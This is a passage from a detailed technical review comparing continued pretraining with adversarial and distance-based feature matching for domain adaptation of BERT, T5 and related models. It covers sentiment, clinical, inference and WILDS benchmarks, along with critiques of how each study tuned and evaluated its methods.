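Wright and Augenstein cite an earlier paper in which an adversarial head also failed on a transformer, *Does bert need domain adaptation for clinical negation detection?* by Lin, Bethard and colleagues (2020). It tested the head on medical notes, where the task is to decide whether a note affirms or denies a finding, as in "no evidence of pneumonia".

Clinical negation detection had long been a hard case for adaptation. *Negation's Not Solved* found that a system is easy to tune to one collection of notes but hard to make work on others, and that the adaptation techniques of the time did not help consistently. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Clinical Negation Detection*, Miller (2017) tried several methods that need no target labels. They brought only modest gains and performed well below a system trained on target labels.

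According to Wright and Augenstein's summary, Lin and colleagues found that plain BERT did best on clinical notes, ahead of BERT with adversarial training. Adversarial training had also failed to improve on the unadapted pretrained model for product reviews. Clinical notes differ far more than product reviews do from the books and encyclopedia articles BERT was pretrained on, so adversarial training can fail on harder domain shifts as well as easy ones.

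### Where adversarial training helped transformers

Adversarial training remained popular after 2020. The 2022 survey *On the Domain Adaptation and Generalization of Pretrained Language Models* still describes it as the mainstream approach to domain adaptation and lists uses in question answering and sentiment classification. Some of the later results are clearly positive.

Ryu and Lee (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation for BERT Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, changed the order of training for sentiment classification. They first fine-tuned BERT on source labels, then copied the model and trained only the copy's encoder to produce target features that a domain classifier would label as source features. This procedure alone reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, because nothing in the second phase kept the copy from forgetting what it had learned about sentiment.

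Their remedy was distillation, which also trains the copy to reproduce the original model's predictions on source reviews. They soften these predictions by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With scores of 4 and 0, for example, dividing by 20 lowers the probability of the higher-scoring label from 98% to 55%. The copy can then favour the same label as the original without becoming overconfident about the source domain.

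Ryu and Lee tested 30 pairs drawn from six domains: the four Amazon categories, IMDB film reviews, and airline reviews. The table groups their results by how far apart the domains are.

| Pairs | BERT, source labels only | Gradient reversal | Adversarial training with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products only (12) | 85.9 | 84.4 | 86.5 |
| With IMDB, no airlines (8) | 82.7 | 82.0 | 84.2 |
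| With airlines (10) | 80.8 | 81.2 | 83.5 |
| All 30 | 83.3 | 82.7 | 84.9 |

Ordinary gradient reversal lowered scores by 1.5 points between Amazon product categories and raised them by 0.4 when the source or target domain was airline reviews. The version with distillation improved scores in all three groups, but the gain was nearly five times as large with airlines as between products. When the shift between domains is small, there is little performance to recover, and the adversarial term can still damage useful features. Wright and Augenstein ran their sentiment tests entirely on the four Amazon categories, where even the version with distillation gains only about half a point, so they were unlikely to find a benefit.

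The adversarial part seems to matter in this method, because the copy starts out identical to the original and training it only to match the original's predictions would change almost nothing. The baseline scores are reported without the spread between runs, which is a weakness. If they come from a single run per source, one unlucky run could exaggerate several of the gains.

The benefit of an adversarial head varied with the task in aspect-based sentiment analysis, which involves identifying the opinion expressed in a review about each feature of a product. *Syntax-Guided Domain Adaptation for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis* (2022) reports that an adversarial head raised a BERT model's average F1 by 1.08 points over twelve source-target pairs, and calls the effect limited. For the simpler task of finding the words that name an aspect, average F1 rose from 37.5 to 44.1 in the same table.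 Two of the four pairs for this task gained more than 11 points, and the other two gained about a point or less.

Vernikos, Margatina and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adversarial Fine-Tuning as an Effective Regularizer*, instead used the head to keep the encoder from specialising too far and losing general knowledge. They fine-tuned BERT on a labelled task while training the head to distinguish the task's text from unrelated text, such as news or medical papers. With the best of five kinds of unrelated text, validation scores rose by 1.8 points on judging grammatical acceptability, 2.1 on detecting paraphrases, and about half a point on two other tasks. They chose the unrelated text and the strength *μ* using the same validation data, so some of the gain is probably due to selection.

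The tests involved no domain shift, because the training and validation texts came from the same dataset. They included a useful control, in which the encoder helps the head to recognise the domain instead of hiding it. Accuracy on paraphrases was 85.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, 86.7% with the control and 87.5% with adversarial training. More than half of the gain therefore appeared even when the encoder was not trained to hide the domain.

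## Experiments that run both strategies on the same data

A few studies come close to testing the 2020 suggestion directly, starting both strategies from the same model and text. They compare continued pretraining with feature matching, which is any training that makes the features of two domains alike, including training with adversarial heads. Continued pretraining usually did better, with average leads of 0.3 to 3.1 points on product reviews, but some of its largest leads come from runs in which feature matching failed to train properly.

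### Four ways to use the same reviews

Karouzos and colleagues used BERT and the twelve source-target pairs of the four Amazon categories, with up to 20,000 unlabelled reviews per category. The target labels served only for testing. They compared four procedures:

- Fine-tuning on source labels alone, which is the source-only baseline.
- Continued pretraining on the unlabelled target reviews, then fine-tuning on source labels.
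- The same continued pretraining, then fine-tuning with an adversarial head.
- The same continued pretraining, then fine-tuning on source labels while the model goes on predicting masked words in target reviews. This is UDALM, the method they proposed.

UDALM's fine-tuning minimises a mixed loss:

$$L = \lambda\,L_{\text{task}}(\text{source}) + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{mask}}(\text{target}),\qquad \lambda = \frac{n}{n+m}$$

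Here *n* and *m* are the amounts of source and target text in a batch. Each batch held 4 labelled source reviews and 32 unlabelled target reviews, so *λ* was 1/9 and word prediction had 8/9 of the weight.

| Procedure | Mean accuracy | Average spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 89.93 | 0.65 |
| Continued pretraining, then source labels | 90.78 | 0.67 |
| Continued pretraining, then adversarial head | 87.68 | 1.53 |
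| UDALM | 91.74 | 0.38 |

Continued pretraining beat the source-only baseline on eleven of the twelve pairs, and UDALM beat ordinary continued pretraining on eleven. Each mean covers 60 runs, so chance differences between seeds probably don't explain the gains. The gains are still small in practice, since UDALM's 1.8-point improvement over the baseline means about 36 fewer mistakes in 2,000 book reviews.

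The adversarial head lowered accuracy by 3.1 points compared with plain fine-tuning of the same further-pretrained model. With the head, the model also scored below the source-only baseline on every pair.

UDALM's result fits the hypothesis that masked-word prediction during fine-tuning protects what a model has learned about the target domain, but does not prove it, because UDALM also gets more masked-word training in total. With the mixed loss, accuracy rose with longer fine-tuning, from 90.98% after one epoch to 91.65% after three and 91.75% after ten. Karouzos and colleagues did not vary the length of fine-tuning without masked-word prediction, so they did not test whether longer training on source labels alone would have eroded the gain.

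The mixed loss also helps decide when to stop training if there are no target labels for measuring accuracy on book reviews. Stopping at the lowest mixed loss gave 91.74% accuracy, while stopping at the lowest loss on source labels gave 91.30%.

### Why the adversarial head did worse

Karouzos and colleagues report that they tuned the adversarial head more than anything else in the study. They tried strengths of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, as well as a gradual increase, and kept the results from 0.01, which were the best. They had to tune it again whenever they changed the amount of target text.

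Karouzos and colleagues attribute this partly to a loophole in the objective. The encoder can raise the domain loss by making the head classify source reviews as target reviews and target reviews as source. The head is then wrong every time, but the features still separate the domains perfectly. The researchers saw this happen in their runs. A head that keeps training should relearn the swapped labels, so the swap may mean that the encoder was changing faster than the head could follow.

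They also point out that the head is meant to reduce only one term in the bound on target error. Lowering a bound need not lower the error itself, and raising the domain loss can also raise the task loss. Their measurements support the second point. Across the four procedures, models with higher error on source reviews also had higher error on target reviews, and the adversarial model did worse on the task itself. In plots of its features for DVDs and kitchen goods, source and target reviews lay close together, but the arrangement of positive and negative reviews was distorted. This resembles the early tagging experiment, in which random compression brought two domains together by discarding information the tagger needed.

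### An adversarial head that helped

Du, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial and Domain-Aware BERT for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis*, reached the opposite result on the same twelve pairs. They trained BERT further on unlabelled reviews, a step they call post-training, and then fine-tuned it with an adversarial head. They also tested each part alone, so their results show what each one contributes.

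| Starting model | Without adversarial head | With adversarial head |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 88.25 | 88.56 |
| Post-trained BERT | 89.37 | 90.12 |

Post-training alone raised accuracy by 1.1 points, and the head alone raised it by 0.3. Adding the head to the post-trained model raised accuracy by a further 0.75 points, with gains on eleven of the twelve pairs. The paper does not report how much results varied between runs, but a gain on so many pairs is probably real. The two strategies can therefore work together, and researchers may not have to choose between "a better prior" and "a better posterior".

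Post-training differs slightly from continued pretraining because it adds a second task. Besides predicting masked words in target reviews, the model has to decide whether two sentences both come from the target domain or one comes from elsewhere. This second task teaches BERT to recognise domains, which the adversarial head later trains it not to do. Du and colleagues argue that the head works better when the features that mark a domain are already distinct.

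They removed each task in turn on the three pairs with books as the target. The averages over those pairs are:

| Post-training tasks | Adversarial head | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 87.8 |
| None | Yes | 88.1 |
| Domain recognition only | Yes | 88.4 |
| Masked words only | Yes | 88.6 |
| Both | No | 88.9 |
| Both | Yes | 89.3 |

The two tasks helped about equally. Du and colleagues report no result for masked-word prediction alone without a head, which would be ordinary continued pretraining, so their experiment cannot show how much of the 1.1 points came from word prediction. Post-training for fewer than 5,000 steps brought almost no benefit on electronics to kitchen goods, the only pair for which they varied the number of steps.

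Karouzos and colleagues compare UDALM's 91.74% with the 90.12% of Du and colleagues and count the difference as an advance. But their source-only baselines differ by almost exactly as much, 89.93% against 88.25%. Measured from its own baseline, UDALM gained 1.81 points and the combined method gained 1.87, with about a fifth as much unlabelled text per category. The two studies therefore give no reason to rank one method above the other. (The UDALM paper also prints the earlier per-pair scores with source and target swapped, which does not affect the average.)

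The disagreement over the adversarial head is harder to settle. After further pretraining, the head raised scores on these reviews by 0.75 points in one study and lowered them by 3.1 in the other. Du and colleagues increased its strength gradually from 0 to 1, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because Karouzos and colleagues also tried a gradual schedule. The domain-recognition task is the most obvious remaining difference, but neither study tested whether it keeps the head from lowering scores.

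### Matching features without a domain classifier

Some of this instability comes from training two networks against each other. Malik, Kashyap and colleagues (2023), in *UDAPTER*, avoid it by measuring the distance between the domains with a fixed formula and adding that distance to the loss. The formula is the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(s,s')} + \overline{k(t,t')} - 2\,\overline{k(s,t)},\qquad k(a,b)=e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

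The function *k* measures how similar two embeddings are, from 1 for identical ones down to 0 for distant ones. The bars denote averages over pairs of source texts, pairs of target texts, and pairs with one of each. The result is positive if texts resemble others from their own domain more than they resemble texts from the other domain. With *σ* = 1, one source embedding at 0 and one target embedding at 2 give a squared discrepancy of 1 + 1 − 2*e*<sup>−2</sup>, or 1.73. Moving the target embedding to 1 lowers it to 0.79, and moving it to 0 lowers it to zero.

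UDAPTER combines several values of *σ*, so that both small and large gaps count, and adds up the distances at every layer of BERT. It leaves BERT's own weights frozen and trains adapters, which are small extra layers inserted into the network. The main version minimises

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{task}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{distance}}$$

with *λ* rising from 0 to 1 during training. The rise is steep. By the formula in the paper, *λ* is 0.46 after a tenth of the training, 0.85 after a quarter and 0.99 at the halfway point, so the model does most of its matching early and then learns the task.

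Malik and colleagues tested 20 pairs from five Amazon categories (clothing, baby products, books, cameras and films) and 20 pairs from MNLI, a language inference dataset with five genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone conversations. All scores are F1, averaged over pairs.

| Method | Amazon | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters, source labels only | 83.72 | 74.45 |
| UDAPTER | 85.16 | 74.98 |
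| Adapters with adversarial head | 81.91 | 73.16 |
| Full BERT with adversarial head | 49.28 | 75.13 |
| Full BERT, target labels | 87.40 | 79.02 |

UDAPTER scored 1.4 points higher on reviews and 0.5 higher on MNLI than the same adapters without matching. On reviews, it closed about two fifths of the gap to training on target labels, though part of that gap comes from comparing adapters with full fine-tuning. The adversarial head collapsed on Amazon, where each category had only 1,440 training reviews, but trained normally on MNLI, where each genre had about 70,000 examples. Malik and colleagues used one adversarial strength for every domain pair without much tuning, so the collapse shows that the method is fragile when data are scarce but doesn't show how well it could do. They proposed UDAPTER as a substitute for continued pretraining that needs less compute, but did not test continued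 pretraining itself.

### Forty pairs with T5

*How Useful is Continued Pre-Training for Generative Unsupervised Domain Adaptation?* (Uppaal, Li and Hu, 2024) made the missing comparison on the same 40 pairs, but with T5, which writes its answer as text. In its version of continued pretraining, T5 fills in masked words in both source and target text and then learns the task from source labels. Both methods trained only a small set of numbers that rescale the activations inside the network.

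| Dataset | UDAPTER | Continued pretraining | Labels from both domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 89.02 ± 2.17 | 89.34 ± 0.48 | 92.66 ± 0.45 |
| MNLI | 70.19 ± 1.71 | 74.12 ± 0.68 | 78.14 ± 0.25 |

On Amazon, each method won ten pairs, and two significance tests showed no difference between them. Continued pretraining's slightly higher average depends on two pairs with films as the source, where UDAPTER's scores varied by 16 and 19 points across three runs. On the other 18 pairs, UDAPTER averaged 89.9 and continued pretraining 89.2. Feature matching might do as well or better if failed runs could be detected and discarded, but that is hard without target labels.

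On MNLI, continued pretraining outperformed UDAPTER on 15 of 20 domain pairs, and significance tests confirmed the difference. Its lead was 3.9 points, but it shrinks to 2.8 without the fiction to government documents pair, where UDAPTER's results were unstable, averaging 54.3 with a spread of 23.4.

The study has no source-only baseline, so the MNLI result may mean that continued pretraining helped or that UDAPTER hurt performance. The second explanation is plausible because, in the original paper, UDAPTER with BERT scored about 75 F1 on the same pairs, and adapters without any matching scored 74.5. T5 with continued pretraining scored no higher than either, though the comparison is rough because the earlier figures are F1 scores for a different model.

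### Larger models

Uppaal and colleagues tested other models on a single pair, clothing to films. GPT-2 is an early next-word model, and T0 is a version of T5 trained to follow written instructions on many labelled tasks. The last two columns show results with only 32 labelled source reviews.

| Model | UDAPTER | Continued pretraining | UDAPTER, 32 labels | Continued pretraining, 32 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
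| T5 base | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 66.0 | 75.8 | | |
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 65.2 | 92.0 | 84.8 | 89.9 |
| T0, 3 billion parameters | 51.8 | 93.8 | 81.8 | 93.9 |

With UDAPTER, the two large models scored 65.2 and 51.8 when trained on all the source labels, the second close to guessing. With 32 labels they scored 84.8 and 81.8. More labels should not lower a model's score by 20 or 30 points, so the runs with all the labels probably failed to optimise. Uppaal and colleagues conclude that the advantage of continued pretraining grows with model size, but optimisation failure may be the explanation instead.

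The batch size may be the cause. Uppaal and colleagues cut it from eight examples to one for the large models. If the distance penalty also used one source review and one target review at a time, it reduces to 2 − 2*k*(*s*,*t*), and lowering it pulls each pair together even when one review is positive and the other negative. The size comparison may also have used a weaker form of UDAPTER. It lists 78.6 for the base model instead of the 81.3 given elsewhere, and 78.6 is the score of a variant with fixed weights on the two losses.

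T0's score of 93.8 is also weak evidence for continued pretraining. Its training tasks included judging the sentiment of Amazon and film reviews, so it needed little adaptation, and it scored the same with 32 labels as with all of them. The GPT-2 result is cleaner because neither method failed outright. Continued pretraining led by almost 10 points, which suggests that its benefit extends to models trained on next-word prediction, although this is only one pair of results.

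### Which text helps, and why

Using T5 base on the same pair, Uppaal and colleagues varied the text for continued pretraining and kept the fine-tuning fixed.

| Text for continued pretraining | Accuracy on clothing | Accuracy on films |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing reviews only | 93.3 | 76.5 |
| Film reviews only | 92.9 | 82.3 |
| Both | 93.5 | 83.3 |

Adding film reviews raised accuracy on films by almost 7 points and hardly changed accuracy on clothing. The first row is the closest the study has to a source-only baseline. That model trained for just as many steps on clothing reviews, which controls for extra training. So, on this pair at least, the gain from continued pretraining came from the target text.

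Accuracy on films also depended on how much of the text was masked. It peaked at 83.3% with the usual 15% of words masked, and fell to 78.8% with either 5% or 30% masked and to about 70% with 90% masked. Accuracy on clothing stayed above 92% throughout. Heavy masking removes most of the context, so the model learns little about how people write film reviews, and the clothing labels cannot make up for it.

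To find out what the model learns from word prediction, Uppaal and colleagues scored each word *w* by its link to a class *c*:

$$\log\frac{p(w\mid c)}{p(w)}$$

Here *p*(*w*|*c*) is how common the word is in texts of that class, and *p*(*w*) is how common it is overall. If a word is twice as common in positive reviews as in all reviews, its score is log 2. Words such as "loved" score high. To predict a hidden "loved" in a film review, a model has to use other clues such as "fascinating", so it may learn which words carry the same sentiment.

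They then pretrained one model by masking only high-scoring words and another by masking only low-scoring ones, and fine-tuned both with 256 source labels. Accuracy on films was 78.0% when high-scoring words were masked, 72.8% when low-scoring words were masked and 81.2% with random masking. Predicting sentiment words teaches the model more about sentiment than predicting neutral ones, but a mixture works best. With an instruction-trained T5 and full fine-tuning, the three scores differed by at most 2 points, so the effect depends on how much the model already knows. The explanation also fits sentiment better than language inference, where the answer depends on how two sentences relate rather than on which words appear.

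### Whether continued pretraining hides the domain

The studies disagree about what continued pretraining does to the features. Karouzos and colleagues used 2,000 reviews from each domain to measure the proxy A-distance between source and target features in each fine-tuned model. On average over the twelve domain pairs, the adversarial head lowered the distance, as intended. Continued pretraining lowered it by a similar amount, although its objective does not include reducing the distance. UDALM, the most accurate of the four models, had a distance close to that of the source-only model.

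Uppaal and colleagues plotted T5's embeddings after continued pretraining and found that clothing and film reviews formed separate groups, but a single straight line could still separate positive from negative reviews in both. Du and colleagues plotted post-trained BERT's embeddings for books and electronics and found four clusters, one for each combination of domain and sentiment.

These findings may not conflict. The post-trained BERT had been trained to recognise domains, so separate clusters are expected. T5 had been trained on text from both domains, while BERT in the UDALM study had been trained only on the target. A two-dimensional plot of one pair of domains is also a poor substitute for a measured distance, because it discards most of the dimensions in which the domains could differ or overlap.

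The evidence is clearer on how much the distance between domains matters for accuracy. In the UDALM study, continued pretraining and the adversarial head reached about the same distance, but their accuracies differed by 3.1 points. UDALM was more accurate than either, even though it left the domains easier to tell apart. Good transfer therefore doesn't require making the domains hard to tell apart, which agrees with Shen and colleagues' account for images.

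A shorter distance between domains can still accompany better transfer. Du and colleagues measured this distance for three of their models. It was longest for original BERT, shorter with the adversarial head, and generally shortest with both post-training and the head. Accuracy rose in the same order. They did not measure the post-trained model without the head, so their results don't show whether its gain of 1.1 points came with a longer distance. None of the three studies removed passages that could belong to either domain, which would be the most direct test of Shen and colleagues' account.

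### Tuning, compute and one set of reviews

Continued pretraining takes more compute than feature matching. Karouzos and colleagues needed two hours on two GPUs for each target category, then an hour on one GPU for each pair of categories. Their adversarial head started from the same further-pretrained model, so the extra compute cannot explain its failure. Uppaal and colleagues trained continued pretraining in two phases and UDAPTER in one. When they merged the two phases, gradually shifting the weight from word prediction to the task, accuracy in adapting from clothing to films stayed at 83.3%. The longer schedule therefore doesn't explain continued pretraining's advantage on that pair.

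The merged version, which resembles UDALM, did no better than finishing word prediction first. Giving the two losses equal weight throughout cut accuracy to 75.0%, with a spread of 5.7 points. Keeping word prediction during fine-tuning therefore doesn't reliably help by itself, and the weighting of the losses can matter more than whether training has one phase or two.

Tuning favoured different sides in different studies. Karouzos and colleagues tuned the adversarial head more than their own method, which makes the head's poor result more convincing. Uppaal and colleagues appear to have chosen the number of training steps based on runs of continued pretraining on one pair. They also trained UDAPTER with a learning rate 30 times as high as Malik and colleagues had used, though they were training a different kind of weight. They tried several variants of the distance penalty on one pair, and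 none did better than the original.

The studies also overlap in their data. Du and colleagues, Karouzos and colleagues, and Wright and Augenstein used the same four Amazon categories, and the other two studies took five categories from the same 2007 collection. Agreement among the five studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement across separate datasets would be. The collection's balanced classes should suit feature matching, but the product categories are similar enough that it has little error to remove. The only other dataset is MNLI, and the comparison on it lacks a source-only baseline.

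### Comparisons from 2026

More recent work offers some support for feature matching. In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) kept several pretrained models frozen and trained a small network on their embeddings of labelled product and restaurant reviews, with and without an adversarial head, a distance penalty or both. They tested the network on film reviews and financial news. On film reviews, neither method nor the combination raised any model's F1 by more than 0.003. On financial news, the combination raised the F1 of a general model with 0.6 billion parameters from 0.309 to 0.637.

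That gain of 33 points starts from a very low base. A classifier that called every item negative would score 0.28 on this test set, so the unadapted model was probably giving nearly the same answer every time. The test set has only 93 examples, the result comes from one run, and the matching used the same texts as the test. This result is reasonable evidence that feature matching can substantially improve a model that has failed on a distant domain, but not of how much it usually adds.

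FinBERT, a version of BERT with further pretraining on financial text, scored 0.902 on the same news without any matching. Adding an adversarial head lowered the score to 0.796, while adding a distance penalty raised it to 0.923. Tran and colleagues suggest that the head erased useful financial features. These results may overstate the benefit of continued pretraining, because the best-known public version of FinBERT was also fine-tuned on labelled sentences from this dataset. If Tran and colleagues used that version, its high score owes much to those target labels.

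Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, tested continued pretraining and UDALM on social media posts rather than product reviews, but did not test feature matching. They transferred BERT between three collections of hateful and harmless posts, which gave six source-target pairs. They measured AUC, the probability that the model scores a random hateful post higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5.

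| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Source labels only | 0.672 |
| Continued pretraining on target posts | 0.711 |
| UDALM | 0.715 |
| Labels from the two other collections | 0.731 |
| Target labels written by LLaMA-3 | 0.861 |

Continued pretraining improved all six transfers, by 0.005 to 0.122. UDALM added almost nothing further, which again suggests that its extra point on Amazon reviews may not carry over to other tasks. Adding a second labelled collection helped more than either method, even when Shubeli and colleagues limited the training posts to the number in the largest single collection.

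The largest gain came from having LLaMA-3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, label the target posts and then fine-tuning BERT on LLaMA-3's most confident labels. The collections use different definitions of hate, and a model cannot learn a new collection's definition from unlabelled text. However, on one collection, 35% of LLaMA-3's confident labels disagreed with the human labels.

LLaMA-3's training data may have included these public collections, which would inflate the accuracy of its labels. Shubeli and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with OLMo-7B, a model whose pretraining data are public, and BERT reached 0.875. At least a third of the test posts appeared in OLMo's pretraining text. On another dataset, OLMo-7B's own predictions still reached an AUC of 0.870 after the researchers removed every match they found.

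## Benchmarks with common tuning rules, and reviews of many studies

Direct comparisons of continued pretraining and feature matching often tuned one method more than the other, and most used product reviews. Benchmarks that apply the same tuning rules to every method reduce this imbalance, and literature reviews cover a wider range of text. Neither shows a clear advantage for continued pretraining. In the largest benchmark, no method helped on text, and in one comparison on clinical notes, an adversarial head did better than continued pretraining.

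### One protocol for every method

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, created WILDS 2.0 by adding 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the WILDS datasets. Two of the eight contain text. In Amazon-WILDS, a model learns from 245,502 labelled reviews and predicts star ratings for reviewers who wrote none of them. The unlabelled text is 268,761 other reviews by these test reviewers. In CivilComments-WILDS, a model learns from 269,038 labelled comments to detect toxicity, and the unlabelled text is 1.55 million more comments.

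The metrics for both datasets focus on the reviewers or groups for which a model is least accurate. For Amazon, the metric is accuracy on the reviewer at the tenth percentile. For CivilComments, it is the lowest accuracy across 16 groups, each defined by a demographic identity mentioned in the comment and by whether the comment is toxic.

Every method started from DistilBERT:

- Standard training fine-tunes on the labelled text alone.
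- CORAL adds a penalty, $\lVert m_S-m_T\rVert^2+\lVert C_S-C_T\rVert^2$, for differences in the mean *m* and covariance *C* of the features between labelled and unlabelled text.
- The adversarial head treats the labelled and unlabelled text as its two domains.
- Pseudo-labelling lets the model label the unlabelled text and then trains it on the labels it is most confident about.
- Masked pretraining is continued pretraining on the unlabelled text.
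- Full labels reveals the true labels of the unlabelled text, which gives a rough idea of how much room there is to improve.

For each method and dataset, Sagawa and colleagues tried ten random settings and kept the one that did best on labelled validation data. On Amazon, the validation data came from a third set of reviewers, so the choice used no ratings from the test reviewers. The table shows accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs for the main scores.

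| Method | Amazon, average | Amazon, 10th percentile | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.0 | 54.2 ± 0.8 | 89.8 | 66.6 ± 1.6 |
| CORAL | 71.7 | 53.3 ± 0.0 | | |
| Adversarial head | 71.7 | 53.3 ± 0.0 | | |
| Pseudo-labelling | 71.6 | 52.3 ± 1.1 | 90.3 | 66.9 ± 2.6 |
| Masked pretraining | 71.9 | 53.9 ± 0.7 | 89.4 | 65.7 ± 2.3 |
| Full labels | 73.6 | 56.4 ± 0.8 | 89.9 | 69.4 ± 0.6 |

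No method that used unlabelled text clearly beat standard training. CORAL and the adversarial head have no CivilComments scores because the labelled and unlabelled comments come from the same distribution, so there is no difference for these methods to reduce. Amazon is therefore the only text dataset here that compares the two strategies, and masked pretraining scored 0.6 points higher than the adversarial head.

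That difference is smaller than the effect of a single review on one reviewer's accuracy. The Amazon test set has 100,050 reviews by 1,334 reviewers, or 75 each, so each review changes a reviewer's accuracy by 1.33 points. A score of 53.3% means 40 correct out of 75. Three runs would give the result for standard training, 54.2 ± 0.8, if two got 41 right and one got 40.

CORAL and the adversarial head have identical scores and standard deviations on Amazon. This could be a copying error, but coincidence is also plausible because the measure is coarse. The results would match if every run of both methods scored 40 out of 75, and average accuracy hardly varied between methods. If the adversarial result is genuine, it partly answers the objection that Wright and Augenstein's heads were too weak. Sagawa and colleagues searched strengths from 0.1 to 10, at least 30 times the earlier value of 0.003,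 and the head still didn't help DistilBERT on reviews.

### Why masked pretraining did not help

Sagawa and colleagues' results differ from the gains that Gururangan and colleagues had reported. Sagawa and colleagues suggest this is partly because online comments and product reviews resemble BERT's pretraining text more than scientific papers do, so the model had less to learn.

This can explain a small gain better than it can explain no gain. DistilBERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, so reviews were probably less familiar to it than to RoBERTa, whose training data included web pages. Yet Gururangan and colleagues, using RoBERTa, and Karouzos and colleagues, using BERT, each found a gain of almost a point on reviews.

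The second explanation is that both text datasets measure performance on subgroups, whereas earlier work adapted models to new kinds of text. The way the datasets were built supports this. In the Amazon dataset, the training and test reviewers come from the same population, and in CivilComments, 92% of the unlabelled comments come from the same articles as the labelled ones. In both cases, masked pretraining supplied more text of a kind the labelled data already covered.

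The results with full labels also fit this explanation. Revealing the ratings of the test reviewers' other reviews raised the tenth-percentile score by only 2.2 points, and instead revealing 2.9 million ratings by other reviewers, over ten times as many, raised it by 0.5 points. If that many labelled reviews barely help the reviewers for whom predictions are least accurate, unlabelled reviews are unlikely to help them much. Some people's star ratings may be hard to predict from what they write. Chance alone doesn't explain the low score, because the tenth percentile would be about 65% if every reviewer were equally easy to predict.

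The number of labeled examples is a third possible explanation. DAPT's gain on RCT nearly vanished with the full labeled set, and both WILDS text datasets have more labeled examples than RCT.

Sagawa and colleagues tuned the settings of every method except masked pretraining, which they left untuned to save computation. They pretrained for 1,000 steps of 8,192 sequences, about 30 passes over the Amazon text and 5 over the comments, and tuned only the fine-tuning that followed. Uppaal and colleagues found that changing only the share of masked words could shift target accuracy by several points, so better settings might have helped. But the adversarial head was also at a disadvantage, because its ten trials had to cover its strength, two learning rates and the ratio of unlabelled to labelled text.

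These results are good evidence that unlabelled text does little for poorly served subgroups when labels are plentiful, but they are little evidence about the shop's problem, where the target is a new product category and labels are scarce.

The image datasets give a wider comparison. The pretraining method here was SwAV, a contrastive method, applied to unlabelled images. Each dataset uses a different measure, and higher scores are better.

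| Task | Standard training | SwAV pretraining | Adversarial head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | 82.0 | 91.4 | 68.4 |
| Land use, later years | 34.8 | 36.3 | 34.6 |
| Wealth, new countries | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Animals, new cameras | 32.2 | 29.0 | 31.9 |

Pretraining beat the adversarial head on three of the four tasks, but it beat standard training on only two. Its largest gain was on the tumour task, where the standard model started from random weights, so that gain includes the benefit of having any pretraining at all. Pretraining with SwAV took about three days on four GPUs, while the adversarial head took less than a day on one.

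### Choosing settings without target labels

Even WILDS used labelled validation data from outside the training domains. A shop with labelled DVD reviews and unlabelled book reviews has no such data. It could choose its settings by accuracy on held-out DVD reviews, but it may then reject the methods that help most on book reviews.

To check their own code, Sagawa and colleagues trained models on labelled photographs from DomainNet and tested them on sketches. They used labelled sketches to choose the settings, as earlier studies had done. FixMatch, in the table below, is a form of pseudo-labelling that trains a model to give a heavily altered image the same label as a lightly altered copy.

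| Method | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82.5 | 35.9 |
| CORAL | 79.1 | 33.6 |
| Adversarial head | 77.8 | 39.4 |
| SwAV pretraining | 79.0 | 38.2 |
| FixMatch | 80.8 | 50.2 |

Anyone choosing a method by its accuracy on photographs would pick standard training and miss a 14-point gain on sketches. The adversarial head had the lowest accuracy on photographs but beat standard training on sketches. Choosing the strength of the head by accuracy on photographs would also tend to favour a weak one.

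Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured the effect of the selection rule directly. Their benchmark, DomainBed, has seven image datasets and covers domain generalisation, in which a model sees no target data during training, as in the PADA experiments. They trained 45,900 networks, trying 20 random settings per method and repeating the whole study three times. They then chose among the settings in three ways:

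- by accuracy on held-out data from the source domains
- by leaving out one source domain at a time and testing on it
- by accuracy on labelled data from the target domain, which a real user would not have

The table shows average target accuracy for five of the nine methods. MMD is the distance penalty from UDAPTER. Invariant risk minimisation trains a model to learn features for which the same classifier is best in every domain.

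| Method | Source validation | Leave one domain out | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| Adversarial head | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

Tuning with target labels improved standard training by about 2 points, more than any adaptation method did when the tuning rule was held fixed. A paper can therefore report a gain that comes entirely from tuning. MMD appears to beat standard training by 2.4 points if only MMD is tuned with target labels. Its lead is 0.5 points when both use target labels, and it is 0.2 points behind when both use source validation. Many of the differences between adaptation methods on product reviews are no larger than this tuning effect.

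The choice of rule also changes the ranking. Invariant risk minimisation is eighth of the nine methods with source validation and second with target labels. Nearly all of that rise comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset in which a digit's colour is a misleading clue to its label. Even with target labels, the method averages 1.8 points below standard training on the other six datasets. The adversarial head trails standard training under all three rules, so its poor result doesn't depend on how Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings.

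*Moment Alignment* (2025), another image study, defends the use of target labels as the more realistic tuning rule because people are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a little target data. A shop could label 100 book reviews, but with accuracy near 90%, the standard error would be 3 points. A sample that size is large enough to catch an adversarial head that has collapsed, but too small to choose between methods that differ by a point. The shop might also do better by training on those labels than by tuning with them.

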